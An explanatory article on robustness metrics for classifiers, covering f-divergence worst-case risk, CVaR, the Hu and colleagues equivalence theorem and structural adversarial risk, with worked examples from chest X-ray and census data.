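# Robustness metrics for classifiers beyond worst-case risk under 0-1 loss

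## Error rate, distribution shift and worst-case risk

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, for example "pneumonia" or "healthy" to a chest X-ray. A robustness metric scores how well a classifier works when the data differ from those used to train and test it. One natural metric is the classifier's error rate on the worst distribution of data that lies close to the original one. This metric is flawed if "close" means a small f-divergence (a family of measures defined below) and one simply counts errors, because it then ranks deterministic classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rate. Hu and colleagues proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016). Researchers have since proposed metrics that avoid the problem, mostly by changing which shifts count as possible.

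### Losses and error rates

Let x be an input, y its correct label, and p the reference distribution, from which the training and test pairs (x, y) are drawn. The 0-1 loss of a classifier on a pair is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of this loss under p is the error rate, also called the ordinary risk or the misclassification rate. Accuracy is one minus the error rate.

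Holland (2024) points out in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* that the error rate determines the entire distribution of the 0-1 loss, which takes only two values. If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time, its loss is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. By contrast, the average squared error does not determine the distribution of squared errors, since two models can have the same average while one makes many small mistakes and the other a few large ones.

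Developers rarely train on the 0-1 loss directly, because a small change to a model's parameters usually flips no predictions, which leaves the training algorithm no slope to follow. They use a smooth surrogate loss instead, such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives the correct label probability 0.9 has a cross-entropy of about 0.11, and one that gives it 0.6 has about 0.51, though both predictions are correct and so have a 0-1 loss of 0. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method, chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Developers normally still use the 0-1 loss for the final test because, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) note in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, accuracy is what people care about.

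### When the data change

The error rate describes a classifier's performance only under p. *NeuroPlast*, a study of small networks for medical images, trained a classifier on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou. The classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on other films from the same collection. The researchers then ran it, without retraining, on normal and viral-pneumonia films from a database assembled in Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, so the error rate rose almost tenfold, from 2.1% to 20.5%. The classifier still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but it flagged about four in ten healthy patients as ill.

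Drops are not always this large. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies of diagnostic models for CT and MRI scans and found that performance typically fell modestly at outside hospitals. The worst result came from a neck fracture detector. The share of uninjured patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients, but that study had only 100 cases and the reviewers rated its patient selection at high risk of bias.

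Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how a test score can mislead in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network can learn to use this difference between the two hospitals, which does not help it rank patients in Indiana.

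A distribution shift is any difference between p and the distribution q that a classifier is used on. In the hospital data, at least two kinds of shift occur together. The proportions of ill and healthy patients vary, and so does the appearance of the films. The distinction matters because some metrics can represent only changes in proportions.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

Developers usually do not know q, so they cannot collect data from it and measure the error rate there. The minimax approach is to specify a set of distributions that might plausibly occur, called the uncertainty set, and find the classifier's highest expected loss on any distribution in the set. A low value guarantees that the expected loss is low on every distribution in the set, but the guarantee does not cover distributions outside it.

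Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the idea of optimizing against the worst distribution in a set to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early uncertainty sets likewise contained every distribution with given moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets include some that plentiful data would rule out. J. Andrew Bagnell's *Robust Supervised Learning* (2005) brought worst-case distributions into the training of classifiers, and Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) gave the general treatment of sets that contain every distribution within a chosen f-divergence of a reference distribution p. The radius of such a set is adjustable, and at radius zero the set contains only p, so the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk.

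One use of the worst-case risk is to train on it, choosing the parameters that make it as small as possible. This is what "distributionally robust optimisation" usually means. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, did this on simulated data in which they gradually rotated the true boundary between two classes. They measured average hinge loss, a surrogate for 0-1 loss. Their robust models had a higher loss than ERM when nothing had shifted, and a clearly lower one once the rotation was large.

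One can also use worst-case risk to compare finished models without changing how they are trained. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, choose evaluation over training because, in their view, worst-case training often yields overly conservative models and does not scale to the largest ones, whereas any model can be evaluated, however it was built. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) also uses the worst case to assess a model that has already been trained.

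A robustness metric is a tool for comparing classifiers, normally under the 0-1 loss. Training on a surrogate loss can produce a classifier that differs from the ERM one, but that does not establish that comparing their worst-case error rates will show which is more robust.

### f-divergences and the density ratio

An f-divergence measures how far a distribution q is from p. Let r = q/p be the density ratio, which says how many times more common an example is under q than under p. Pick a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The divergence is then

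D(q, p) = the average under p of f(r).

If q equals p, then r is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. The choice f(r) = r log r − r + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence, which penalizes large ratios much more heavily.

Suppose that 10% of the films in the reference data show pneumonia, that 20% do so at a new hospital, and that the two places differ in no other way. The density ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2 on the pneumonia films and 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, on the rest. Its average under p is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, as it must be for q to be a probability distribution. The Pearson divergence is 0.1 × (2 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.89 − 1)², or about 0.11. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.04. Duchi and Namkoong multiply the Pearson divergence by ½, and *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under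 Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) does the same, so a radius of 0.1 in their papers is a radius of 0.2 under the definition above.

With the ratio in hand, the worst case over an f-divergence ball of radius δ becomes a problem about weights:

adversarial risk = the largest average under p of r × loss,

where r is never negative, r averages 1 under p, and f(r) averages at most δ under p. One can picture an adversary who chooses r after seeing where the classifier does badly.

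This adversary can only reweight examples. On a sample of n examples, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) sets out, the density ratio is a list of n weights that average 1. The adversary can count one film three times and another half a time. It cannot blur a film, change its label or add one from a scanner absent from the data, because an example with probability zero under p stays at zero whatever its weight. The Kullback-Leibler and Pearson divergences impose this limit without an extra condition, because they are infinite for any q that puts probability where p has none. Some other f-divergences, such as total variation, stay finite for such q, and Kuhn and colleagues note that Ben-Tal and colleagues excluded new examples with an explicit condition.

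The hospital data give a measure of how much this leaves out. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise which hospital system a film came from. It was right on 99.98% of the Mount Sinai test films and wrong on only 12 of the 22,062 NIH films. An adversary reweighting NIH films to imitate Mount Sinai would therefore have to put nearly all the weight on at most about 0.05% of them, and the density ratio on those films would average more than 1,800. The Pearson divergence of that shift is also above 1,800, compared with 0.11 for doubling the pneumonia rate. A ball of any sensible radius therefore includes the change in prevalence but not the change of hospital. Metrics built on the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into another, do allow inputs to change.

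Adversarial risk, as Hu and colleagues use the term, keeps every input the same and changes only how often each one occurs. The name can mislead, because most of the literature uses it for risk when the inputs themselves are altered. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) defines it through the worst input within a small distance of each x, as when an attacker alters a few pixels of a photograph. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) likewise describes an adversary who corrupts the inputs to a trained model, and calls this the focus of most earlier work on adversarial robustness.

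### Conditional value at risk

A simpler way to restrain the adversary is to cap the weights. The conditional value at risk at level α, or CVaR, is the largest average of r × loss when the weights r average 1 and never exceed 1/α. With ten examples and α = 0.2, no weight can exceed 5, so the adversary maximizes the average by giving the two highest losses a weight of 5 each and the rest a weight of 0, which makes CVaR the mean of those two losses. In general, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, and α = 1 gives the ordinary average.

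The measure comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined it as a portfolio's expected loss beyond a high quantile, typically the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. Their quantile level β is 1 − α. For convenience, they assumed that losses vary continuously, with no single value carrying positive probability. The 0-1 loss violates this assumption because all its probability falls on two values, 0 and 1, so the capped-weight definition that Zhai and colleagues use is safer for classifiers.

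A distribution q satisfies the cap r ≤ 1/α exactly when p is a mixture of q and some other distribution, in which q has weight at least α. CVaR is therefore the expected loss in the worst subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data, as Duchi and Namkoong explain. They also show that the cap is an f-divergence constraint, with f equal to 0 up to 1/α and infinite beyond it.

### Two classifiers with the same error rate

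Suppose 90% of the examples in a dataset belong to group A and the other 10% to group B. The groups might be two hospitals that share a test set, or speakers with a common and a rare accent. Two classifiers make the following errors.

| | Share of data | Error rate of classifier 1 | Error rate of classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Group B | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| All data | 100% | 10% | 10% |

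On 1,000 examples, classifier 1 makes 90 errors in group A and 10 in group B. Classifier 2 makes 45 errors in group A and 55 in group B, where it does worse than random guessing between two labels. Both make 100 errors in total, so they have the same ordinary error rate, 10%.

Most people would call classifier 1 more robust, presumably because they imagine group B becoming more common. If group B became rarer, classifier 2 would have the lower error rate. An adversary who can reweight single examples can ignore the groups and put more weight on the 100 examples that each classifier gets wrong. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on which shifts we consider.

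## 2016–2018: the proof that worst-case reweighting ranks classifiers by error rate

The two classifiers in the table above get the same score against an adversary who can reweight single examples, whichever f-divergence limits the shift and however large the radius. Weihua Hu, Gang Niu, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama proved the general result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, posted in 2016 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They were mainly interested in training. They found that in classification, contrary to their expectation, minimising the loss on the worst nearby distribution mostly produces the same classifier that best fits the training distribution. Of their three main theorems, Theorem 1 is the one that matters for metrics.

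### The equivalence theorem

Fix a reference distribution p, an f-divergence and a radius δ above zero. Write R for a classifier's error rate and R_adv for its adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss. Then for any two classifiers, 1 and 2:

- If R_adv(1) < 1, then R_adv(1) < R_adv(2) exactly when R(1) < R(2).
- If R_adv(1) = 1 and R(1) ≤ R(2), then R_adv(2) = 1.

When the adversarial risk is below 1, then, it ranks classifiers in the same order as the error rate, with the same ties. An adversarial risk of 1 means that the adversary can shift all the probability onto the classifier's mistakes. Every classifier with a higher error rate then also has an adversarial risk of 1, so the adversarial risk can tie classifiers with different error rates, but it never reverses their order.

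The theorem also holds when both scores are computed on a finite sample. Hu and colleagues apply the result to hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as regularisation strength. A developer who picks the setting with the lowest worst-case error rate, hoping for robustness, will pick the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

### The proof

Under the 0-1 loss, the average of r × loss for a classifier with error rate e is the share of the total weight that falls on its errors, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting some errors more than others.

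Suppose the adversary gives four errors the weights 1, 2, 4 and 5. Replacing each weight with their mean, 3, leaves the total weight on the errors unchanged, and the weights over the whole dataset still average 1. But it lowers the four examples' contribution to the Pearson divergence from 0 + 1 + 9 + 16 = 26 to 4 × 4 = 16. For any convex f, the average of f(r) is at least f of the average r (Jensen's inequality), so averaging the weights this way never raises the divergence. The same argument applies to the correctly classified examples. Some optimal adversary therefore uses only two weights, r₁ on all the errors and r₀ on everything else.

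These two weights must satisfy e·r₁ + (1 − e)·r₀ = 1. Let q = e·r₁, which is the error rate after the shift. Then r₁ = q/e and r₀ = (1 − q)/(1 − e), and the adversarial risk is the largest q between e and 1 for which

e·f(q/e) + (1 − e)·f((1 − q)/(1 − e)) ≤ δ.

The left side is the f-divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability q and the other with probability e. The problem depends on the classifier only through e, not on which examples it gets wrong or which group they belong to, so two classifiers with the same error rate have the same adversarial risk. If e = 0, there are no errors to reweight, and the adversarial risk is 0 at any radius.

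The data-processing inequality gives a shorter proof. It states that an f-divergence cannot grow when each example is replaced by a function of it. If we replace each example by one bit recording whether the classifier gets it right or wrong, the reference distribution becomes Bernoulli(e) and the shifted distribution becomes Bernoulli(q), where e and q are their error rates. Every distribution in the ball therefore has an error rate q for which the divergence of Bernoulli(q) from Bernoulli(e) is at most δ. The two weights above attain any such q, which gives the same formula.

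It remains to show that a higher error rate gives a higher adversarial risk. Using the Pearson divergence with a radius of 0.5, we can compare classifiers with error rates of 10% and 15%. The adversary can raise the first classifier's error rate to 31.2% by giving the errors a weight of 3.12 and the rest a weight of 0.76, which brings the divergence to 0.5. For the second classifier, weights of 2.08 and 0.81 are enough to reach 31.2%. Both are closer to 1, and the divergence is only about 0.21. The adversary can therefore raise the error rate further, to 40.2%, before the divergence reaches 0.5.

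Hu and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. If the worse classifier's error rate is below q, the error rate the adversary reached against the better one, the adversary needs less divergence to reach q and can use the rest to exceed it. If the worse classifier's error rate is q or more, the adversary can raise it further with any positive radius, unless it is already 1.

### Formulas for the worst case

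With the Pearson divergence, f(r) = (r − 1)², the two-coin divergence simplifies to

(q − e)²/e + (q − e)²/(1 − e) = (q − e)²/(e(1 − e)).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for q gives

adversarial risk = e + √(δe(1 − e)),

capped at 1. The cap applies from e = 1/(1 + δ) upwards, which is an error rate of two thirds when δ = 0.5. Aigner-Horev and colleagues give the same formula for their halved version of the divergence.

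The standard deviation of the 0-1 loss is √(e(1 − e)), so the adversarial risk is the mean loss plus √δ standard deviations. *Distributionally Robust Optimization is a Multi-Objective Problem* (2025) identifies the standard deviation as the measure of sensitivity to small shifts for every smooth f-divergence, not just the Pearson divergence. Under the 0-1 loss, the standard deviation adds no information because the error rate already determines it.

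CVaR has a simpler formula. The adversary gives each error the maximum weight, 1/α, until no probability is left, so CVaR at level α is min(1, e/α). Zhai and colleagues derived this formula in 2021 to prove the equivalence directly for CVaR. They showed that the deterministic classifier with the lowest error rate always has the lowest CVaR, and that the two scores have the same set of best classifiers if some classifier has an error rate below α. If none does, every classifier has a CVaR of 1. With α = 0.05, for example, classifiers with error rates of 5% and 40% both have a CVaR of 1.

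The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no such closed form, but one can find q numerically from the two-coin condition. The following table gives the adversarial risk for several error rates.

| Error rate | Pearson, δ = 0.5 | Kullback-Leibler, δ = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 31.2% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 100% |
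| 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every column is in the same order, but the values differ greatly, especially for accurate classifiers. A Kullback-Leibler adversary can make a one-in-a-thousand mistake more than a hundred times as common. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that as e approaches zero, the worst case shrinks only like δ/log(1/e) under Kullback-Leibler and like √(δe) under Pearson. The same δ therefore means something quite different under different divergences.

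With the Pearson divergence and δ = 0.5, both classifiers in the two-group example score 0.312, but their worst-case distributions differ. For classifier 1, whose errors are spread evenly, group B stays at 10% of the data while the error rate in both groups rises from 10% to 31%. For classifier 2, group B grows to about 21% of the data and its error rate rises from 55% to 83%. In both cases the adversary triples the frequency of exactly the examples that the classifier gets wrong, even within a group, and it is hard to think of a change of hospital or speakers that would do this.

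### Earlier and later versions of the result

Operations researchers had reached much of this by 2013. They study how to make a bad event, such as a shortage, unlikely. *Ambiguous Probabilistic Programs* (Hu, Hong and So, 2013; a different Hu) considers the case where the probabilities are uncertain. It limits how far they can shift using the likelihood ratio, another name for the density ratio r, and shows that minimising the worst-case probability of the event amounts to minimising its ordinary probability. If the event is a classifier's error, this is the main part of Theorem 1.

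A more general property, law invariance, underlies both results. A worst case is law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the decision's loss under p. Shapiro's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming* discusses this property for sets of distributions close to a reference distribution. Worst cases over f-divergence balls are law-invariant, so under the 0-1 loss they can depend only on the error rate.

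In 2024, Holland extended this under the name "criterion collapse" and showed that changing how the losses are summarized seldom helps. Under the 0-1 loss, the average of any fixed function g of the loss equals g(0) + e(g(1) − g(0)), a straight line in the error rate e. Quantiles of the loss also collapse, in the sense that a classifier with the lowest error rate always has the lowest quantile. The tilted risk collapses too. It is (1/γ) log of the average of exp(γ × loss), and it gives extra weight to large losses when γ is positive.

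The exceptions that Holland found among these summaries are not better metrics. Variance, for instance, does not always rise with the error rate e. The variance of the 0-1 loss is e(1 − e), so it is the same for a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time and one that is wrong 95% of the time. Minimising it leads to either the most accurate classifier or the least accurate one.

### Robust training on a surrogate loss

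Hu and colleagues' Theorems 2 and 3 cover training on a surrogate loss, which Theorem 1 does not. Two misclassified examples can have very different cross-entropies, so an adversary can increase the weighted loss by weighting them differently.

Theorem 2 concerns an ideal learner that knows p exactly and can choose any measurable function of the input. The Bayes-optimal classifier for p gives each input its most probable label, and no classifier has a lower error rate under p. A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if minimising its ordinary average over all functions gives this classifier. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses have this property for two classes, as does softmax cross-entropy for several. If the loss is calibrated and treats the classes symmetrically, and f is differentiable, then any function that minimises the worst-case surrogate loss also predicts the Bayes-optimal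 label almost everywhere that the worst-case distribution puts probability.

That distribution may give some inputs zero weight, and a robust solution can predict anything on those inputs. However, at least one robust solution agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier almost everywhere under p. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a bounded loss, every robust solution does, because the adversary never reduces a weight to zero.

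For example, suppose that 70% of the X-rays with a certain appearance show pneumonia, but the robust solution labels them healthy. A calibrated loss favours the label that is most probable after reweighting, so the adversary must have weighted the healthy X-rays more than 7/3 times as heavily as the pneumonia X-rays. But a classifier that predicts "healthy" has a higher loss on the pneumonia X-rays. Moving some weight to them would raise the loss without raising the divergence, because it would bring the two weights closer together. The adversary's weights were therefore not the worst possible, so the robust solution cannot label these X-rays healthy.

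Theorem 3 covers the more realistic case of finite data and a limited family of models. It applies to any model that outputs a single number and is differentiable in its parameters, including linear models and neural networks for two classes, provided the loss is also differentiable. If robust training stops at a stationary point, where the slope of its objective is zero, the same parameters are also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. Steeper means that the slope of the original loss is multiplied by a nonnegative factor, here the adversary's weight, that never shrinks as the loss grows.

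Steepening a loss gives badly misclassified examples more influence, as the logistic and exponential losses show. Let m be the margin, which is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. The slope of the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) never exceeds 1 in size, while the slope of the exponential loss e^(−m) has no limit. The ratio of the two slopes is 1 + e^(−m), which is the exponential of the logistic loss. A Kullback-Leibler adversary weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/γ), where γ depends on the radius. When γ is 1, robust training on the logistic loss therefore has the same stationary point as ordinary training on the exponential loss. At a margin of −4, the slope is 54.6 in size for the exponential loss and 0.98 for the logistic loss, so a mislabeled example with that margin can outweigh dozens of correctly labeled ones under robust training.

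Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training, like ERM, aims at the classifier that is best for the training distribution, and only adds sensitivity to outliers. A lemma makes this plausible by showing that if the original loss is convex, calibrated and margin-based, the steeper loss is too, provided that the adversary gives some weight to examples on the decision boundary. But Theorem 3 is weaker than their conclusion. The steeper loss depends on the adversary's weights at the solution, so nobody can write it down before training. Calibration also guarantees the best classifier only if the learner can choose among all functions.

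Holland constructs a case where the model is limited to two scoring rules, which always give opposite answers, and there are only three possible inputs. The numbers can be chosen so that rule 1 is wrong on 10% of the data by a wide margin, with a logistic loss of 4.02 there and 0.13 elsewhere. Rule 2 is then wrong on the other 90% by a smaller margin, with a loss of 2.13 there and 0.02 elsewhere. At α = 0.15, the CVaR of the logistic loss is about 2.72 for rule 1 and 2.13 for rule 2, so robust training would choose rule 2 despite its 90% error rate. The CVaR of the 0-1 loss is 0.67 for rule 1 and 1 for rule 2, so it favours rule 1, as it must. When the model is limited, robust training can therefore lead away from the ERM classifier to one that may do worse in the worst case the developer meant to guard against.

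Holland confirms that the pattern of Theorem 2 holds for a further class of criteria in two-class problems when the learner can choose any function. These criteria include the tilted risk but not CVaR, which can have inaccurate solutions because it gives many examples no weight.

Holland also trained networks on four standard image datasets with several such criteria, choosing each method's setting by its accuracy on held-out data. For the tilted risk, the best setting in every trial on every dataset was γ = 0, which is plain ERM. All the methods, including CVaR and the worst case over a Pearson ball, reached essentially the same test accuracy but differed in average cross-entropy and in the size of the parameters. These results agree with the theory, though the tests used unshifted data.

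Theorem 3 also covers regression, but regression differs from classification because developers usually test a model with the loss they trained it on, such as squared error. A model that is robust under the training loss is then also robust under the test loss. The worst case can also distinguish between models with the same average loss. Suppose that one model has a squared error of 1 on every example, and another has 0 on 90% of them and 10 on the rest. Both average 1, but over a Pearson ball of radius 0.5 the first model's worst case is still 1, and the second's is about 3.12. Sensitivity to outliers remains a problem, and Hu and colleagues advise users to make sure that their regression data contain no outliers.

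### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Adversarial risk ranks classifiers by error rate, but its value differs from the error rate and is useful as a bound. If a classifier has an error rate of 10% under p, its error rate is at most 31.2% on every distribution within a Pearson divergence of 0.5 from p. The bound is tight because the two-weight adversary reaches it.

Engineers use such bounds under the name of rescaled risk levels. A chance constraint requires that some failure have at most a given probability. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) handles uncertain probabilities by lowering that limit and then solving the ordinary problem. Likewise, guaranteeing that a classifier's error rate is at most 5% throughout a Pearson ball of radius 0.5 requires an error rate of at most 0.42% under p. Guaranteeing 1% requires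 at most about 0.019%.

Although the ranking is unchanged, the guarantee can take much more data. In these figures, cutting the target to a fifth cuts the permitted error rate to less than a twentieth. In 2026, Aigner-Horev and colleagues worked out how much more data this takes. If some classifier in the family makes no errors, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε to bring the ordinary error rate below ε, and to 1/ε² to bring the Pearson worst case below ε. If no classifier is perfect, both numbers grow as 1/ε², with a larger constant for the worst case when the radius is large. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors is close to optimal in all these cases, so the worst-case guarantee requires more data but not a new method. The corresponding rates for the Kullback-Leibler divergence are still unknown.

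Hu and colleagues call adversarial risk too pessimistic as a robustness metric. They rightly object to the ball of shifts it covers, which includes shifts that single out a classifier's mistakes, although no smaller number is a valid bound for the whole ball. Doubling the pneumonia rate from 10% to 20%, as in the earlier example, has a Pearson divergence of 0.11. At that radius, the bound is 20% for any classifier with a 10% error rate. A classifier that misses every case of pneumonia and makes no other mistake reaches 20% under this shift, while one that is wrong on 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy stays at 10%. The bound is valid for both but identical, so a hospital can't use it to choose the second.

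A developer who is concerned about every shift in the ball, and none outside it, needs no special metric, because the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one. Few developers are in that position. They usually have some idea of what will change, such as the mix of patients or the make of scanner, and the adversarial risk does not use that information.

### The conditions behind the theorem

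The proof depends on the following conditions. The metrics that came later each give up at least one of them.

- **The loss takes only the values 0 and 1.** With other losses, two models can have the same average and different worst cases.
- **The classifier is deterministic.** If it chooses its answer partly at random, its expected loss on an example can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
- **The adversary can give every input–label pair its own weight.** Levelling the weights across all the errors must be a permitted move. It no longer is if examples in the same group must share a weight, as in the replacement metric that Hu and colleagues proposed.
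- **The adversary can only reweight.** If the inputs themselves can move, it matters how close the correctly classified examples lie to the decision boundary, which the error rate does not measure.

The comparison must also use the same reference distribution and the same radius for both classifiers.

The third condition can still hold when the adversary reweights inputs without regard to their labels. If every input has only one possible label, as Zhai and colleagues assume, weighting an input is the same as weighting its input-label pair, and the theorem still holds. But if 30% of the films with a given appearance come from healthy patients and 70% from ill ones, a weight on that appearance applies to both groups. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" then has an average loss of 0.3 on those films, and the adversary cannot weight its errors separately from its correct answers.

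## 2018: structural adversarial risk as a replacement metric

The adversary in the equivalence theorem can single out a classifier's mistakes. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* proposes a replacement metric that prevents this. It assumes that every example belongs to a category z, such as a hospital, an age band or the class label itself. The adversary may change how common each category is, but not the data inside it. If the categories are "ill" and "healthy", a new hospital may have twice as many ill patients, but their films look the same as before and the classifier misses the same share of them. Hu and colleagues call the highest error rate under such shifts the structural adversarial risk. The classifier does not need z as an input, but whoever evaluates it must know z.

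### Definition

Let p(z) be the share of the data in category z, and R(z) the classifier's error rate there. Because nothing changes inside a category, the density ratio is the same for all its examples. Call this shared weight w(z) = q(z)/p(z). Then

structural adversarial risk = the largest value of Σ p(z) w(z) R(z),

where the weights are never negative, Σ p(z) w(z) = 1 and Σ p(z) f(w(z)) ≤ δ.

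The last condition still limits the f-divergence between the two full distributions, but it now involves only the category proportions. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same restriction in preference learning, where the categories are safety categories of prompts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full distributions also reduces there to the divergence between category frequencies.

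The proof of the equivalence theorem gave all the errors one weight and all the correct predictions another. An adversary that must weight every example in a category equally can do that only if each category contains only errors or only correct predictions. If the classifier is wrong on 55 of 100 examples in a category, extra weight on the 55 errors also goes to the 45 correct predictions. Structural adversarial risk therefore depends on the error rate in each category, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Two classifiers with the same average error rate can have very different category error rates.

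The metric can change the ranking only if there is more than one category and some categories contain more than one example. With a single category, the adversary cannot change anything, so the score is the error rate. If every example has its own category, the score is the old adversarial risk.

### The decomposition for the Pearson divergence

Write R for the overall error rate and σ for the standard deviation of the error rate across categories, with each category counted according to its share:

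σ² = Σ p(z) (R(z) − R)².

Now write each weight as w(z) = 1 + v(z). The weights average 1, so v averages 0, and the Pearson constraint requires the average of v² to be at most δ. The error rate after the shift is

R + Σ p(z) v(z) (R(z) − R).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum cannot exceed √δ × σ. It reaches this limit when v(z) is proportional to R(z) − R, that is, when the adversary adds weight to each category in proportion to how far its error rate is above average. This gives

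structural adversarial risk = R + √δ σ, with w(z) = 1 + √δ (R(z) − R)/σ.

The formula holds for moderate δ, as long as no weight is negative, which requires that no category's error rate be more than σ/√δ below the average. For larger δ, the adversary gives no weight to the categories with the lowest error rates, and the score rises more slowly than the formula predicts until all the weight is on the worst category.

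Hu and colleagues interpret the first term as the error rate without a shift and the second as the sensitivity to the shift the user specified. The old adversarial risk uses the standard deviation of the 0-1 loss instead of σ. The variance of that loss is the variance between categories plus the variance within them. Structural adversarial risk keeps only the variance between categories, which the error rate does not determine.

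In the two-group example, classifier 2 is wrong on 5% of group A and 55% of group B. Its σ² is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225, so σ is 0.15. With δ = 0.5, its score is 0.10 + 0.707 × 0.15, or about 0.206. The adversary weights group A by 0.76 and group B by 3.12, which raises group B from 10% to 31% of the data. Classifier 1 is wrong on 10% of both groups, so its σ is 0 and its score stays at 0.10. The following table adds a third classifier, which is wrong on 15% of both groups.

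| | Error rate | σ | Adversarial risk, δ = 0.5 | Structural adversarial risk, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 10% | 0 | 31.2% | 10% |
| Classifier 2 | 10% | 15% | 31.2% | 20.6% |
| Classifier 3 | 15% | 0 | 40.2% | 15% |

The structural score gives different values to the two classifiers that tied under the old score. It also ranks classifier 3 above classifier 2, even though classifier 3 makes more errors on the reference data. The equivalence theorem rules out such a reversal for the old score.

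### Estimating the score

Estimating the score requires held-out examples with known labels and categories. If n_z of the n examples belong to category z, then n_z/n estimates p(z), and the classifier's error rate on those n_z examples estimates R(z). With the Pearson divergence, the formula above then gives the weights and the score. If any weight is negative, one has to solve the constrained problem numerically, which is easy because it has only one unknown per category.

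With the Kullback-Leibler divergence the weights are

w(z) = exp(R(z)/γ) / Σ p(z′) exp(R(z′)/γ),

where the sum runs over all categories z′ and one searches for the value of γ at which the divergence equals δ. A smaller γ concentrates the weight on the worst categories. For classifier 2 and δ = 0.5, γ is about 0.23 and the weights are 0.56 and 4.95. Group B then makes up almost half the data, and the score is about 0.30 instead of the Pearson 0.206.

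The estimate needs enough examples in each category, because chance differences between categories look like real ones. If a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of 100 equally sized categories, its true structural score is 10%. But in a test set of 1,000 examples, with ten per category, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, which raises the estimated Pearson score at δ = 0.5 to nearly 17%. With 200 examples per category, the estimate would be about 11.5%.

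### The 2018 experiments

Hu and colleagues compared ERM with training that minimises the structural risk of a surrogate loss. They used eight datasets and linear softmax models, which score each class by a weighted sum of the inputs and turn the scores into probabilities. They set δ to 0.5 and randomly split each dataset 50 times. They considered shifts in the proportions of the classes and shifts in the proportions of sub-categories within broader classes.

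On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, ERM had an error rate of 15.3% on unshifted data and a structural (worst-case) risk of 30.4%. Structural training raised the error rate to 18.7% but lowered the structural risk to 19.1%.

The ERM scores may reflect a much higher error rate on high earners, who make up about 24% of the people in Adult. A classifier that was wrong on 40% of high earners and 8% of everyone else would have an error rate of about 16% and, under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a structural risk of about 31%, close to the scores for ERM. The two scores for structural training are so close that its error rates on the two classes can differ by only about one percentage point. Compared with the assumed ERM rates, structural training would have halved the error rate on high earners and more than doubled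 it on everyone else. At these rates, the ERM classifier would remain more accurate until high earners made up about a third of the population.

Structural training gave no improvement on satimage, a dataset of satellite image patches labelled by type of ground, when the class proportions could shift. A linear model may be unable to separate some of the classes, in which case reweighting the training data will not lower their error rates much.

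These experiments are weaker evidence of robustness than the Adult figures suggest. The structural risk on the test data used the same categories and δ as training, so structural training was scored on the quantity it optimises, except that 0-1 loss replaced the surrogate loss. The results show that a lower structural risk in training can carry over to new examples, but not that the chosen shifts resemble those a classifier would face in use.

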